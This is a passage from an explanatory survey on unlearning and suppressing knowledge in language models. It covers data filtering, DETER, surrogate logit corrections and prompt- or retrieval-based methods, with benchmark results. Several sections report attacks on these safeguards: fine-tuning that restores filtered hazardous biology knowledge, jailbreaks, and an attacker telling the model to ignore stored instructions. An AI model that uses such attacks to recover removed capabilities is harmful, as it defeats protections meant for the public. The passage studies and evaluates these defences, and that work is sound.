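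The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of biology papers, over ten times as much as the post-training defences withstood. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either. The biology fine-tuning was a very large attack by the standards of this research, but it took only about 17 hours on two chips, while the filtering run had taken a day and a half on 80.

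Filtering doesn't prevent a model from using information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues supplied the abstract of a relevant paper along with each question, the filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. The researchers also added documents with false biological facts to the training data. This often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, possibly because the documents familiarised them with the subject's vocabulary.

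Casper and colleagues, several of whom co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, note that filtering appears to work for whole fields of science or engineering but not for toxicity, the tendency to comply with harmful requests, or some narrow scientific topics. One group of researchers found the filtering used for gpt-oss ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to tell why some filters work and others fail. A model might also infer dangerous knowledge from the harmless documents that a filter lets through.

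Developers of biological models already filter their training data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for the genome model Evo 2 excludes viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes animals and plants, and the data for the protein model ESM3-open excludes many viral proteins. The paper also notes that if hazardous knowledge is trained into a removable part of the model, the developer can publish the model without that part and keep a complete version for trusted users. With filtering, the developer would have to train a second model to offer both versions.

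### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole page, even if only one sentence on it matters. Models can learn from such fragments. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from English pages that occasionally quoted a few words of it.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and tried to preserve the model's knowledge of biology, the most closely related subject. They used a sparse autoencoder to label medical tokens in a sample of text, then trained a small classifier on those labels to label the rest. They tested two versions of the filter, one that keeps medical tokens in the model's input but doesn't train it to predict them, and one that replaces them with a meaningless placeholder.

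The models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the training computation to match the medical text performance of a model trained with the medical tokens replaced, and about 1/30 to match one trained with document filtering. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology.

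To measure durability, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model. At 1.8 billion parameters, the model with replaced tokens needed 13 times as many fine-tuning tokens as one unlearned with RMU, which scrambles a model's activations on the target subject. The model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as many as the RMU model.

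A model ignorant of medicine can still learn to decline medical questions. After the same refusal training, the model with replaced tokens declined them about twice as often as an unfiltered one, without declining noticeably more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model declined ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Token filtering could also help the private individual, since it could remove the two sentences about them from a long article on their town and leave the rest.

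### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

Filtering leaves the removed documents unused. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) use some of them as examples of what the model should be bad at. They also target medical knowledge, and train models with 113 million to 1.03 billion parameters.

A classifier first ranks the documents by medical content. The developer removes the top-ranked documents, which make up 20% of all tokens, and pretrains the model as usual on the rest. After every 50 steps, the training program takes one step of gradient ascent on documents from the most medical 5%. This step uses five times the current learning rate at the three smaller model sizes and three times at the largest.

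Earlier experiments showed that gradient ascent tends to wreck a finished model, but it did limited damage here. Glarou and Jaggi suggest this is because ordinary pretraining keeps supporting useful predictions on other subjects while the ascent steps work against medical ones. They compared six alternative objectives on their smallest model, and plain gradient ascent gave the best balance between resistance and general performance.

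An optimizer keeps running averages of past gradients and uses them to shape each new step. DETER keeps separate averages for pretraining and for suppression. When both shared one set of averages in a 113-million-parameter model, the loss on biology text rose by 25.60 instead of 0.57. The damage to medical ability also looked much greater at first, but nearly all of the difference vanished within a few steps of fine-tuning.

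The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model needed before it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model of the same size.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
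| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

Glarou and Jaggi applied RMU to a model that had already gone through document filtering, which is why RMU does better than document filtering here but worse in Rathi and Radford's tests. At the largest model size, RMU added about 50% to the recovery time, while DETER multiplied it by 20. DETER's advantage also grew with model size. At 1.03 billion parameters, DETER harmed performance in biology more than document filtering did, but less than RMU or token filtering.

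Still, 2.09 million tokens is only 0.010% of the model's pretraining data, and less than 1% of what O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack on filtered models. The two tests measure different things. A model can probably improve at predicting medical papers quite quickly by picking up their style and vocabulary, which helps less with answering hard questions. On medical questions, DETER's lead over token filtering had disappeared by the end of a longer attack of about 16 million tokens. Glarou and Jaggi say their results don't establish whether the trend continues in larger models or applies to truly hazardous subjects.

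### Does missing information guarantee slow recovery?

Filtering and distillation both assume that relearning is slow when the information is absent from the weights. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that absence alone can't guarantee slow relearning.

Information here means mutual information, which is zero when knowing one thing tells you nothing about another. Under perfect filtering, the mutual information between the excluded documents and the weights is zero. Under perfect unlearning, the mutual information between the correct answers and the model's internal representation of the questions is zero. Neither figure limits how fast the model can learn.

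The simplest proof uses a model with a single weight, a, and an input x that is either 1 or −1. The model outputs a·x, and the correct answer is x. If the developer releases the model with a = 0, it outputs 0 for every input, so its output contains no information about the answer. An attacker who fine-tunes it minimizes the loss ½(a − 1)². The gradient at a = 0 is −1, so one step of size 1 gives a = 1, and the model then answers correctly for both inputs.

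A second example model has two weights, a and b, and outputs a·b·x. With a = 0 and b = 1, the model again outputs 0 for everything, and one step of fine-tuning makes it perfect. With both weights at 0, it gives the same outputs and contains the same information, but both gradients are zero, so fine-tuning doesn't change the weights. In a large model too, many different sets of weights can produce the same behaviour, and some learn faster than others, so any guarantee based only on information has to hold for the fastest.

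The argument applies to filtering because a model can learn from harmless text much of what a dangerous task requires. Leaving out the virology papers makes the weights independent of those papers, but general biology may have prepared the model to learn virology from a few examples. The order of training also matters. In tests on a 160-million-parameter model, Rosati and colleagues found that recovery tended to be faster when the target material had come later in training.

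They also report that the advantage measured in *Deep Ignorance* depends on how the weights are represented and can vanish or reverse without any change in the models' answers. As of early December 2026, O'Brien and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply.

Rosati and colleagues suggest at one point that filtering may add little or no resistance once the representation is taken into account. In their discussion, they claim more narrowly that the result limits what a developer can certify and doesn't show that filtering or unlearning is useless. The narrower claim is better supported, because they prove only that a model without the information may recover quickly, not that every filtered model does.

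A filtered model still lacks the knowledge when someone downloads and questions it, and an attacker still has to find suitable text to train it on. Lee and colleagues' experiment still shows that matching a retrained model's outputs doesn't make relearning slow. The measured recovery times are less certain, because Lee and colleagues and Glarou and Jaggi attacked each model in the form that training had left it in. Their rankings might also change under a different representation.

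### Deciding what to publish

Developers have the best options before they train a model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls data filtering one of the most durable defences but recommends combining it with others. Suppression during pretraining could be one of them, though it is still experimental in models with more than a billion parameters.

For a model that already exists, distillation after unlearning has better evidence than a weight edit alone. A developer that can only edit the weights should assume that a capable downloader will reverse the edit, and decide on that basis whether to publish. The edit may still be worth making for a copyrighted novel or a person's details, where the main concern is ordinary users who don't plan to retrain the model. The developer should also check that routine fine-tuning doesn't bring the material back.

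Attacking the model with fine-tuning before release gives a more realistic picture of the risk than testing it unmodified. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before publishing the weights. They also suggest releasing a model in stages, for instance starting with a small group of testers. If the private individual's request arrives while the model is available only through an API, the developer can still unlearn the details and replace the model for everyone. Once the weights are public, the developer can remove the details only from the next version.

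## Correcting a closed model's token scores with small surrogate models

A customer can't edit a closed model's weights, but if the API returns the model's score for every possible next token, the customer can change those scores before picking a token. The customer uses a surrogate, a smaller model whose weights they control, to work out how much to change each score. The large model keeps everything it learned, so all methods of this kind are suppression.

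### Offset unlearning

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) proposed one such method in *Offset Unlearning for Large Language Models*. It works as follows:

1. Take two identical copies of a small model.
2. Freeze one copy and unlearn the other, using gradient ascent or another weight-editing objective.
3. Give the same text to the large model and to both copies.
4. Subtract the frozen copy's logits from the unlearned copy's, and add the difference to the large model's logits.
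5. Pick a token from the corrected scores, add it to the text and repeat.

The formula is

corrected logits = large model + α · (unlearned copy − frozen copy),

where α sets the strength of the correction. On subjects that unlearning didn't affect, the two copies agree, the difference is close to zero and the large model answers as usual.

Suppose the text so far is "The individual was born in" and only three towns are possible. With α = 1, the correction works out like this:

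| Token | Large model | Frozen copy | Unlearned copy | Corrected logit | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right town | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0.84 | 0.16 |
| Second town | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Third town | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.04 | 0.42 |

The order of the subtraction matters. In their June 2026 comparison of unlearning methods, Xie and colleagues print the formula as frozen minus unlearned. In this example, that order would give logits of 8, 3 and 1 and raise the correct town's probability to 0.99.

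Huang and colleagues calculate the forget loss from the corrected probabilities, rather than from the small copy's alone, and use it to update only the small copy, which therefore learns the change that the large model needs. The large model and the frozen copy never change, so their logits on the training text can be computed once and stored. To provide the large model's logits, the API has to score answers the customer supplies as well as answers the model writes itself.

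The strength, α, can be changed after training. Huang and colleagues asked a model about the genre of an invented author who writes about geology. With α at 0.2, the model repeated the correct answer word for word, and at 0.5 it still named geology. At 1, the value used in training, it answered fluently that the author wrote mythology, and at 5 it produced gibberish.

### Results at matched forgetting

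Huang and colleagues used Llama-2-13B-chat in place of a closed model and two copies of Llama-2-7B-chat as surrogates. They tried to make the model forget 10 of TOFU's 200 invented authors. They ran each unlearning objective twice, once by fine-tuning the large model directly and once through the surrogates. They adjusted the learning rates until every version's answers about the forgotten authors overlapped with the correct ones roughly as much as a retrained model's did (38.9 out of 100).

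The table shows how much the answers on other subjects still overlapped with the correct ones.

| Objective | Retained authors, direct | Retained authors, offset | Real authors, direct | Real authors, offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 51.2 | 41.0 | 52.3 | 75.0 |
| Gradient ascent + KL penalty | 53.0 | 46.1 | 55.8 | 80.4 |
| Gradient difference | 56.8 | 53.4 | 61.4 | 60.6 |
| "I don't know" training | 85.0 | 72.4 | 82.5 | 78.7 |
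| *Retrained model* | 95.8 | 95.8 | 89.5 | 89.5 |

With gradient ascent, the offset preserved knowledge of real authors much better than direct fine-tuning did, but it did worse than fine-tuning on the retained invented authors with every objective. This is probably because the surrogates give similar scores on subjects far from the forget set, which leaves the large model's knowledge of those subjects intact, but distinguish poorly between invented authors. In the case of the private individual, people with similar biographies would be most at risk of being forgotten by accident.

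The training objective also affects how much the scores reveal. With gradient ascent, the offset gave the forgotten answers an average probability of 15.2%, the same as the retrained model. With "I don't know" training, the probability was still 91.5%, so the corrected scores would reveal the answers.

### Subtracting a model that remembers

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, turn the task around. Their method, unlearning from logit difference (ULD), trains a small assistant to remember the forget set and to know nothing else. It then subtracts the assistant's logits from the large model's:

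corrected logits = large model − α · assistant.

On a question about the forget set, the assistant gives the correct token a high score, so subtracting the assistant's scores lowers that token's score most. On any other question, the assistant should give every token the same score, and subtracting the same number from every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

This makes training easier. The assistant learns the forget set by ordinary training, so the loss can't grow without limit as it does in gradient ascent. It also doesn't need examples of everything the large model should keep, because an assistant that was never trained on a subject should have little effect on the large model's token scores for it.

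Ji and colleagues built the assistant from the first 8 of the large model's 32 layers and trained only a small adapter of about 20 million weights. Using the large model's own layers gives both models the same vocabulary but requires access to the large model's weights, so a customer of a closed model would have to find a separate small model with the same vocabulary.

Removing 10% of TOFU's fictitious authors from Llama-2-7B-chat gave a forget quality of 0.48, meaning the test showed no clear difference from a retrained model. Utility stayed at 0.62, but it didn't reflect a drop in overlap on the retained authors from 98.2 to 85.9.

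These results depended on extra training data. Ji and colleagues gave the assistant paraphrases of the facts to be forgotten, so it would recognise them in other wordings. They also added false versions of those facts to the text that the assistant should not learn. Without either addition, forget quality dropped to 10⁻⁷ and overlap on the retained authors to 34.1.

The assistant creates a privacy problem because it holds the data that someone asked to have removed. If the private individual's request led to a ULD correction, the operator would have to train a small model to recite facts about that person and keep it for as long as the correction was in use. A leak of the assistant could expose more than the original model did. Huang and colleagues list as an advantage of offset unlearning that it requires no stored sensitive data after training. Even so, someone who obtained both surrogates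 could compare them and look for the answers whose scores had fallen most.

### Comparing models trained with and without the data

Another version of the correction imitates retraining on a small scale. Suriyakumar, Sekhari and Wilson (2025), in *UCD*, start with a small model that has never encountered the forget set. They train one copy on the forget set and another on the retain set, then correct the large model by the difference:

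corrected = large model − α · (copy trained on forget set − copy trained on retain set).

Suppose leaving out the forget set would lower the right town's score by 4 in the large model and by 2 in the small one, and the same 2-to-1 ratio held for every token. Setting α to 2 would then give exactly the probabilities of a retrained large model. Real models follow such a ratio only roughly, so the correction only approximates retraining.

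On MUSE, a benchmark that includes a set of BBC news articles, the corrected model scored close to a retrained model. With Llama-2-13B as the large model and Llama-2-7B as the surrogates, it scored 36.4 on questions about the forgotten news and 43.9 on questions about the retained news, compared with 38.1 and 46.2 for the retrained model. NPO with retain training scored 28.8 and 34.3, so it forgot too much and lost more of what it should have kept.

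Suriyakumar and colleagues then corrected Llama-2-70B with two 13-billion-parameter surrogates. Forgetting on TOFU was close to that of a retrained model, and utility was about 62%, compared with 45% for the retrained model. They attribute such gains to contrasting two models, which can improve text in general. So large a gap also means that the corrected model doesn't behave like the retrained one. The correction ran on four H200 chips, whereas NPO ran out of memory on eight.

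It can be difficult to find a small model that has never seen the data to be forgotten. Suriyakumar and colleagues left out MUSE's Harry Potter task because they would have had to pretrain a model from scratch to be sure it had never seen the books. The private individual's Wikipedia article poses the same problem, since small models are usually trained on Wikipedia too. Where no clean model was available, they used a model unlearned by another method instead. This improved on that method's own results if they were already reasonable, but didn't fix the poor results of gradient ascent or gradient difference.

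In *Divergence Decoding*, Merchant and Levy (2026) used much smaller surrogates. For TOFU, they used two ready-made one-billion-parameter models, one trained on all the authors and the other on only the retained authors. They did not use a surrogate trained only on the forgotten authors because that set is about a ninth the size of the retain set, so the difference between the models would partly have reflected the amount of training. The corrected model substantially outperformed earlier methods on TOFU and came close to retraining.

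The method's advantage was smaller on MUSE's factual questions, and it was less effective than some other methods at stopping word-for-word recall, a task on which simple filters can do well. Merchant and Levy also tried surrogates that only count which words follow each pair of words. These needed very little compute and suppressed copied passages, but they failed almost entirely on TOFU's more varied questions.

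Running surrogates adds computation to each answer. If the large model has N parameters and each of two surrogates has n, computation rises by a fraction of about 2n/N. Two 1-billion-parameter surrogates add about 3% to a 70-billion-parameter model's computation, while two 7-billion-parameter surrogates more than double that of a 13-billion-parameter model. The added delay can be much smaller because the models can run at the same time. Someone who has the large model's weights can remove the extra computation for each answer by distilling the corrected probabilities into the large model. Merchant and Levy's distillation kept most of the correction's benefit.

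Without that last step, the large model's weights don't change. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) points out that an auditor therefore can't find evidence of deletion in the weights after these corrections, and Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against presenting their correction as permanent deletion.

### Weaker results in a later comparison

Xie and colleagues compared offset unlearning and ULD with their own text-only method, and both did much worse than in the original papers. The table shows their results on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat, scored out of 100.

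| Authors removed | Method | Utility | Overlap, forgotten authors | Probability, forgotten authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | ULD | 76.08 | 12.75 | 21.93 |
| 1% | Offset | 37.89 | 20.28 | 39.49 |
| 5% | ULD | 64.44 | 17.88 | 72.93 |
| 5% | Offset | 35.06 | 25.91 | 69.34 |
| 10% | ULD | 62.46 | 18.69 | 75.89 |
| 10% | Offset | 35.18 | 26.95 | 75.33 |
| *10%* | *Retrained model* | 73.12 | 39.90 | 32.78 |

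ULD did well when only two authors had to be forgotten, although its answers about them overlapped with the correct ones far less than a retrained model's did. When 10% of the authors had to be forgotten, both methods stopped the model from writing out the answers it was meant to forget, but left the probability of those answers close to the original 78.40. With either method, overlap with the correct answers about the retained authors also fell from 91.37 to about 35.

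The way Xie and colleagues ran ULD probably explains much of its poor results. Ji and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001 on TOFU, nearly seven times the rate Xie and colleagues used. Xie and colleagues report using TOFU's ready-made wrong answers only for scoring, which suggests they trained the assistant without the false facts that Ji and colleagues found essential. Xie and colleagues' overlap scores at 10%, 18.69 for forgotten authors and 35.79 for retained ones, are close to the 13.7 and 34.1 that Ji and colleagues got without any of the extra data.

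Offset unlearning is harder to judge. Xie and colleagues don't specify which surrogates or forget loss they used. The reversed sign in their formula could be a misprint. It could also be harmless if they trained the surrogate on the combined output, because training would then adapt to the sign. If they unlearned the surrogate separately and then applied the formula as printed, the correction would have made the forgotten answers more likely.

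However, part of the weakness has appeared elsewhere. Ji and colleagues also reran offset unlearning, and their best version for 5% of the authors had an overlap of 40.9 on the retained authors, almost the same as the 41.0 in Huang and colleagues' own gradient-ascent test. The method itself therefore seems to damage neighbouring facts. The damage to more distant knowledge varies a lot between laboratories. Overlap on real authors was 75.0 or higher in Huang and colleagues' two gradient-ascent tests without retain training, but 32.73 in Xie and colleagues' test at 10%. Ji and colleagues' version with gradient ascent and a KL penalty collapsed to a utility of zero. Huang and colleagues had tuned the learning rate for each objective, while Ji and colleagues used one rate throughout, so the method may work only with careful tuning.

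On WMDP, neither method had much effect. Zephyr-7B answered 50.95% of the hazardous questions correctly before unlearning, 50.63% with offset unlearning and 49.35% with ULD. Its general knowledge hardly changed either. Training ULD for longer made no difference.

Poor settings may again be partly responsible, but ULD may also be unsuited to WMDP, because its assistant lowers the score of an answer only if it has learned that answer. An assistant that has memorised some virology questions may score the four options of a new one about equally, and subtracting four similar scores leaves the large model's choice unchanged. TOFU's questions cover the same facts that the assistant was trained on, whereas WMDP's cover a whole field. The original experiments with both methods concerned specific texts and facts, so there is no good evidence that either can suppress a capability.

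### What commercial APIs expose

All these methods use the large model's score for every token in its vocabulary, which can contain tens of thousands of tokens or more. Commercial APIs return far fewer scores. For example, OpenAI's chat completion API returns log-probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*.

Log-probabilities would work as well as logits, because at any one position the two differ by the same amount for every token. The obstacle is the limit of 20, because the token that a retrained model would output may rank well below the top 20, and the customer can't correct a score that the API doesn't return. In the birthplace example, the 20 tokens might include the right town, a few alternative spellings and the start of several longer phrases that lead to it, but no other plausible town.

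Some of OpenAI's strongest models return no scores. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, tells customers to remove requests for log-probabilities unless they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't allow that setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do, so customers can get scores from these models only by turning off the reasoning that helps with difficult questions. The guide doesn't cover GPT-6.2 Astra, the model used in the reference page's examples.

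When researchers developed these methods, companies were already starting to restrict access to full logits, as Huang and colleagues noted in 2024. Merchant and Levy used the older GPT-4o mini to grade some images because they needed token probabilities, which many newer closed models, such as GPT-5 nano, don't provide.

OpenAI's API also lets customers adjust token scores, through a setting called logit bias. The customer lists tokens and gives each a number from −100 to 100, which the service adds to that token's logit before choosing the next token. A bias of −100 in effect bans the token. Offset unlearning performs the same addition, and the customer can do it without seeing the original scores.

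But the biases stay fixed for the whole request, while the correction from the surrogates changes with every token. For each token, the customer would have to run the surrogates, send their difference as biases, request a single token and add it to the text, so a 300-token answer would take 300 requests. The customer would also have to unlearn the small copy separately, since the API doesn't supply the full scores needed to train it on the combined output.

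A fixed bias is simpler but crude. Banning the name of the individual's home town would remove it even from harmless sentences about the town, and the model might still spell the name with different tokens. OpenAI warns that support for settings varies between models, so a customer should test whether a bias has any effect before relying on it.

Weights & Biases, which sells tools for AI developers, lists logit bias, log-probabilities and top log-probabilities among its API settings. This doesn't guarantee that the API returns scores for every token in the vocabulary.

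### Matching the vocabularies

The surrogate and the large model also need to divide text into the same tokens. The correction adds the two models' scores token by token, so the 500th score from each model must be for the same token. If the large model treats "Edinburgh" as one token and the surrogate splits it into "Edin" and "burgh", the surrogate has no score for the whole word. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn that mismatches could degrade the results, and Ji and colleagues call a shared vocabulary a requirement.

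Merchant and Levy found a way to use surrogates whose vocabulary differs from the large model's. Before use, their program builds a conversion table by looking up each surrogate token's text in the large model's vocabulary. If there is no exact match, it shortens the text until it finds one. A token can also pass its correction to longer tokens that begin with the same letters, so the correction for "Edin" would also apply to "Edinburgh". With this conversion, surrogates from the OLMo, Gemma and Qwen families did nearly as well as surrogates from the large model's own family. The customer still has to know the large model's vocabulary to build the table.

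### Who can use these methods

The score-correction experiments used open-weight models as stand-ins for closed ones, though papers often present the method as a way to make closed models unlearn. Huang and colleagues, Suriyakumar and colleagues, and Xie and colleagues all ran Llama-2 or Zephyr models on their own machines, where they could read every logit. Their results show what a customer could do with the full set of token scores, which OpenAI's documented limits don't allow.

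The people best placed to use these methods already have the weights. Someone who downloads a 70-billion-parameter model but only has enough hardware to run it, not fine-tune it, may be able to train two small surrogates instead. A company that hosts an open-weight model for its customers can keep one copy of the large model and attach different surrogates for different removal requests. The developer of a closed model could also use surrogates to respond quickly to the private individual's request while it prepares a more lasting edit.

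Anyone who passes the model's weights on cannot rely on the correction, because the next user could leave out the surrogates, just as they could leave out a separately published adapter.

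## Steering a closed model with prompts and retrieved instructions

Customers with text-only access to a closed model can still tell it to act as if it had never heard of a subject, show it examples with wrong labels, or retrieve an instruction and add it to the prompt whenever a question concerns the subject. Like the score corrections, these methods are all forms of suppression.

### A fixed instruction

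The simplest method is to put the same instruction before every question. In 2024, Thaker and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter novels. They used a prefix to tell the model to unlearn the series, answer "as if you never knew about it" and keep the unlearning secret. They asked it 300 questions about the books and had GPT-4 rate each answer's familiarity with the series from 0 to 5.

The prefix worked better on stronger models, a pattern Thaker and colleagues link to how well a model follows instructions. The prefix halved Llama-2-7B's familiarity score, but 20 steps of fine-tuning lowered the score further. Llama-2-13B with the prefix did better than the fine-tuned 7B model, and GPT-4 did best, by refusing to answer questions about the books. All of these models are now old.

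The table shows the share of questions Llama-2-7B answered correctly on four additional tests unrelated to Harry Potter.

| Test | Original model | Fine-tuned to forget | With the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-easy (school science) | 0.744 | 0.724 | 0.639 |
| ARC-challenge (harder school science) | 0.440 | 0.414 | 0.455 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.338 | 0.328 | 0.336 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.577 | 0.557 | 0.189 |

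In HellaSwag, a model chooses the most sensible of four endings to a short description, so guessing scores 0.25. With the prefix, the model scored below that. Thaker and colleagues suggest that models like this one may be very sensitive to how a question is worded. A customer who adds a prefix should therefore retest the model on its ordinary tasks.

The method did worse on the two main unlearning benchmarks. On TOFU, a similar prefix didn't change the model's answers, and Thaker and colleagues turned instead to filters that check the output. Their model had just been fine-tuned on the invented authors and could recite most answers word for word, which probably made it less responsive to instructions.

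The prompt prefix tested on WMDP was "If the query can be used to create a weapon, answer incorrectly." It lowered the biology score from 63.7 to 48.7 and the cybersecurity score from 44.0 to 39.8, but it also lowered the MMLU score from 58.1 to 46.1. RMU, which edits the weights, lowered the biology score much further and lowered the MMLU score by only one point.

A fixed prefix also has to name every subject the model should avoid. Thaker and colleagues expect such guardrails to become slower and less effective as the list grows. They see a prefix as a possible stopgap that hides withdrawn data until the developer can fine-tune the model. They assumed users were curious but wouldn't try to trick the model, and they didn't test the prefix against users who did.

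### Showing the model a wrong label

Language models can pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability known as in-context learning. Pawelczyk, Neel and Lakkaraju (2024), in *In-Context Unlearning*, use it to counteract a training record. Suppose a business has fine-tuned a model to rate its customers, and a customer called Alice, whose record had the label "positive", asks the business to remove her data. The business builds each prompt as follows:

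1. Write out Alice's record with a randomly chosen wrong label, such as "neutral".
2. Add a few other training records with their correct labels.
3. Add the record that the model should rate now, and take the next token as the answer.

Training on Alice's record made the model unusually confident about her label. The wrong label lowers that confidence, ideally to the level of a model that never trained on her record. The correctly labelled records keep it from falling too far.

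To test this, Pawelczyk and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a model on different samples of the data, so that half of the copies had trained on any given record. An attacker then tried to tell from a model's confidence whether it had unlearned the record or had never trained on it. At a false alarm rate of 1%, random guessing catches 1% of the unlearned records, so the goal is to keep the attacker's detection rate near 1%. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, the detection rate was lower for in-context unlearning than for gradient ascent in 14 of 16 comparisons.

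Gradient ascent kept accuracy higher for small requests, but its accuracy dropped sharply when it removed 20 records. In-context unlearning kept about the same accuracy however many records it removed. In telling good Amazon product reviews from bad ones, its accuracy stayed within 1% of the original model's.

Unlearning was less effective when the prompt showed the record to be forgotten with its correct label, or replaced it with a random record that had a wrong label. Four or six correctly labelled examples worked best. With only two, the wrong label had too strong an effect, and the attacker did better than before any unlearning.

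The method is much weaker when the answer isn't a label. Pawelczyk and colleagues tried it on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages of text. They gave the records to be forgotten random answers from other questions. Accuracy fell from 72.0% to 68.7% with five records to forget, and from 72.2% to 60.3% with ten. They say it is unclear how to use the method for open-ended writing.

In-context unlearning succeeded only 5.2% of the time when Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested it on open-ended questions in *When Machine Unlearning Meets Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)*. They asked GPT-4o and Gemini five questions about each of 100 Wikipedia topics. GPT-4o then compared the answers before and after unlearning and judged whether the model had forgotten the topic. This was a much harder task than the one Pawelczyk and colleagues had designed the method for. The prompt contained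 question-and-answer pairs about the topic, but the test used different questions, and a wrong answer to one question about a novel is unlikely to make a model forget the rest of the plot.

Longer prompts also take longer to process. In one test on Llama-2-7B, an answer took 0.42 seconds with one record in the prompt and 1.64 seconds with 20. Pawelczyk and colleagues consider the current design unworkable for larger requests and recommend it as a patch until the developer can update or retrain the model. A business that fine-tuned the model through a hosted service could use the patch until it repeats the fine-tuning without Alice's record.

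### Retrieving an instruction when a question matches

A chatbot operator can avoid sending every instruction with every question by storing them and looking up the relevant one. Many chatbots already work this way with ordinary documents. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program called a retriever finds text related to the user's question in a knowledge base, and the system inserts that text into the prompt. Wang and colleagues add entries to the knowledge base that tell the model to keep a subject secret:

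1. Ask a language model to write a short instruction that forbids any answer about the subject.
2. Give the target model this instruction and a question about the subject. If it still answers, write a new instruction and try again.
3. Ask the target model to describe the subject from several angles, five by default.
4. Attach the instruction to each description and store the results.
5. When a user asks a question, search the knowledge base and insert any matching entry into the prompt.

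Questions that match no entry go to the model as usual, so general ability hardly changes. Preparing five topics took about a minute, compared with 79 minutes for gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B-chat.

On the 500 questions about Wikipedia topics, the method succeeded 99.3% of the time, averaged over GPT-4o and Gemini. Wang and colleagues also compared it with other methods on Llama-2-7B-chat. One test used the same kind of topics, and another used samples they had fine-tuned the model on. The table shows the success rates according to the GPT-4o judge.

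| Method | Topics | Training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 35.9% | 75.8% |
| In-context unlearning | 13.8% | 20.7% |
| Offset unlearning | 43.4% | 66.3% |
| Retrieved instruction | 99.8% | 100% |

An entry needs both a description and an instruction. Entries with only a description succeeded just 5.2% of the time, because the model used the description to answer. Entries with only an instruction succeeded 22.5% of the time, mainly because the retriever found them for only about a fifth of the questions.

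GPT-4o was the retriever in the main tests and found the right entry every time. Two cheaper, specialised retrievers found it for about 98% of the questions and missed some that didn't name the topic. They might miss, for example, a question that refers to Harry Potter only as "the boy wizard with the scar".

GPT-4o and the version of Gemini in the study are several generations old, so the exact figures may not hold for current models. The judge also counted refusals as forgetting. A refusal that mentions copyright or confidentiality protects the information, but it also shows the user that the system is withholding something. A model that had never encountered the subject wouldn't respond this way.

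Wang and colleagues also assume that users can't bypass the retriever. This is reasonable for a business whose customers reach the model only through its chatbot, but not when users can open an account with the developer and query the same model directly.

Users can also try to override the instruction with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model ignore its rules. Under three common kinds of jailbreak, the unlearning success rate on GPT-4o stayed above 87%. Wang and colleagues then simulated an attacker who understands the method and tells the model to ignore the stored text. On Llama-2-7B-chat, the success rate for unlearning topics was 83.5% when the attacker knew none of that text and 20.2% when they knew all of it. The operator therefore has to keep the stored text secret, even though it passes through the model with each matching question.

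### Why a later comparison found almost no forgetting

Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, first released in May. They compared several methods that don't change the weights, using Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters that had been trained on TOFU's invented authors. The table shows their results for the smallest model when it had to forget 5% of those authors.

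| Method | Utility | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| In-context unlearning | 0.48 | 0.09 |
| Retrieval-based unlearning | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| Instruction to refuse, added to matching questions | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| Turani and colleagues' own method | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| *Model never trained on the forgotten authors* | 0.60 | 0.65 |

In-context and retrieval-based unlearning scored between 0.00 and 0.09 in every test, no better than doing nothing. The paper calls the score "memorization", but a higher value means more forgetting. It is the harmonic mean of four numbers:

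- 1 − extraction strength
- 1 − exact memorisation
- 1 − the probability of a reworded correct answer
- 1 − p(correct) / (p(correct) + p(wrong))

The last item is a version of the truth ratio, in which p(correct) and p(wrong) are the probabilities of a reworded correct answer and an altered, wrong one.

All four depend on how well the model predicts an answer that the tester supplies, not on the text it generates. A model instructed to answer every question with an apology and a refusal can still fail, because the tester ignores that reply, gives the model the opening words of the true answer and checks whether it predicts the rest.

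A single low value pulls down a harmonic mean, so a score near zero means only that the knowledge was almost intact on at least one of the four measures. It may have been less intact on the others.

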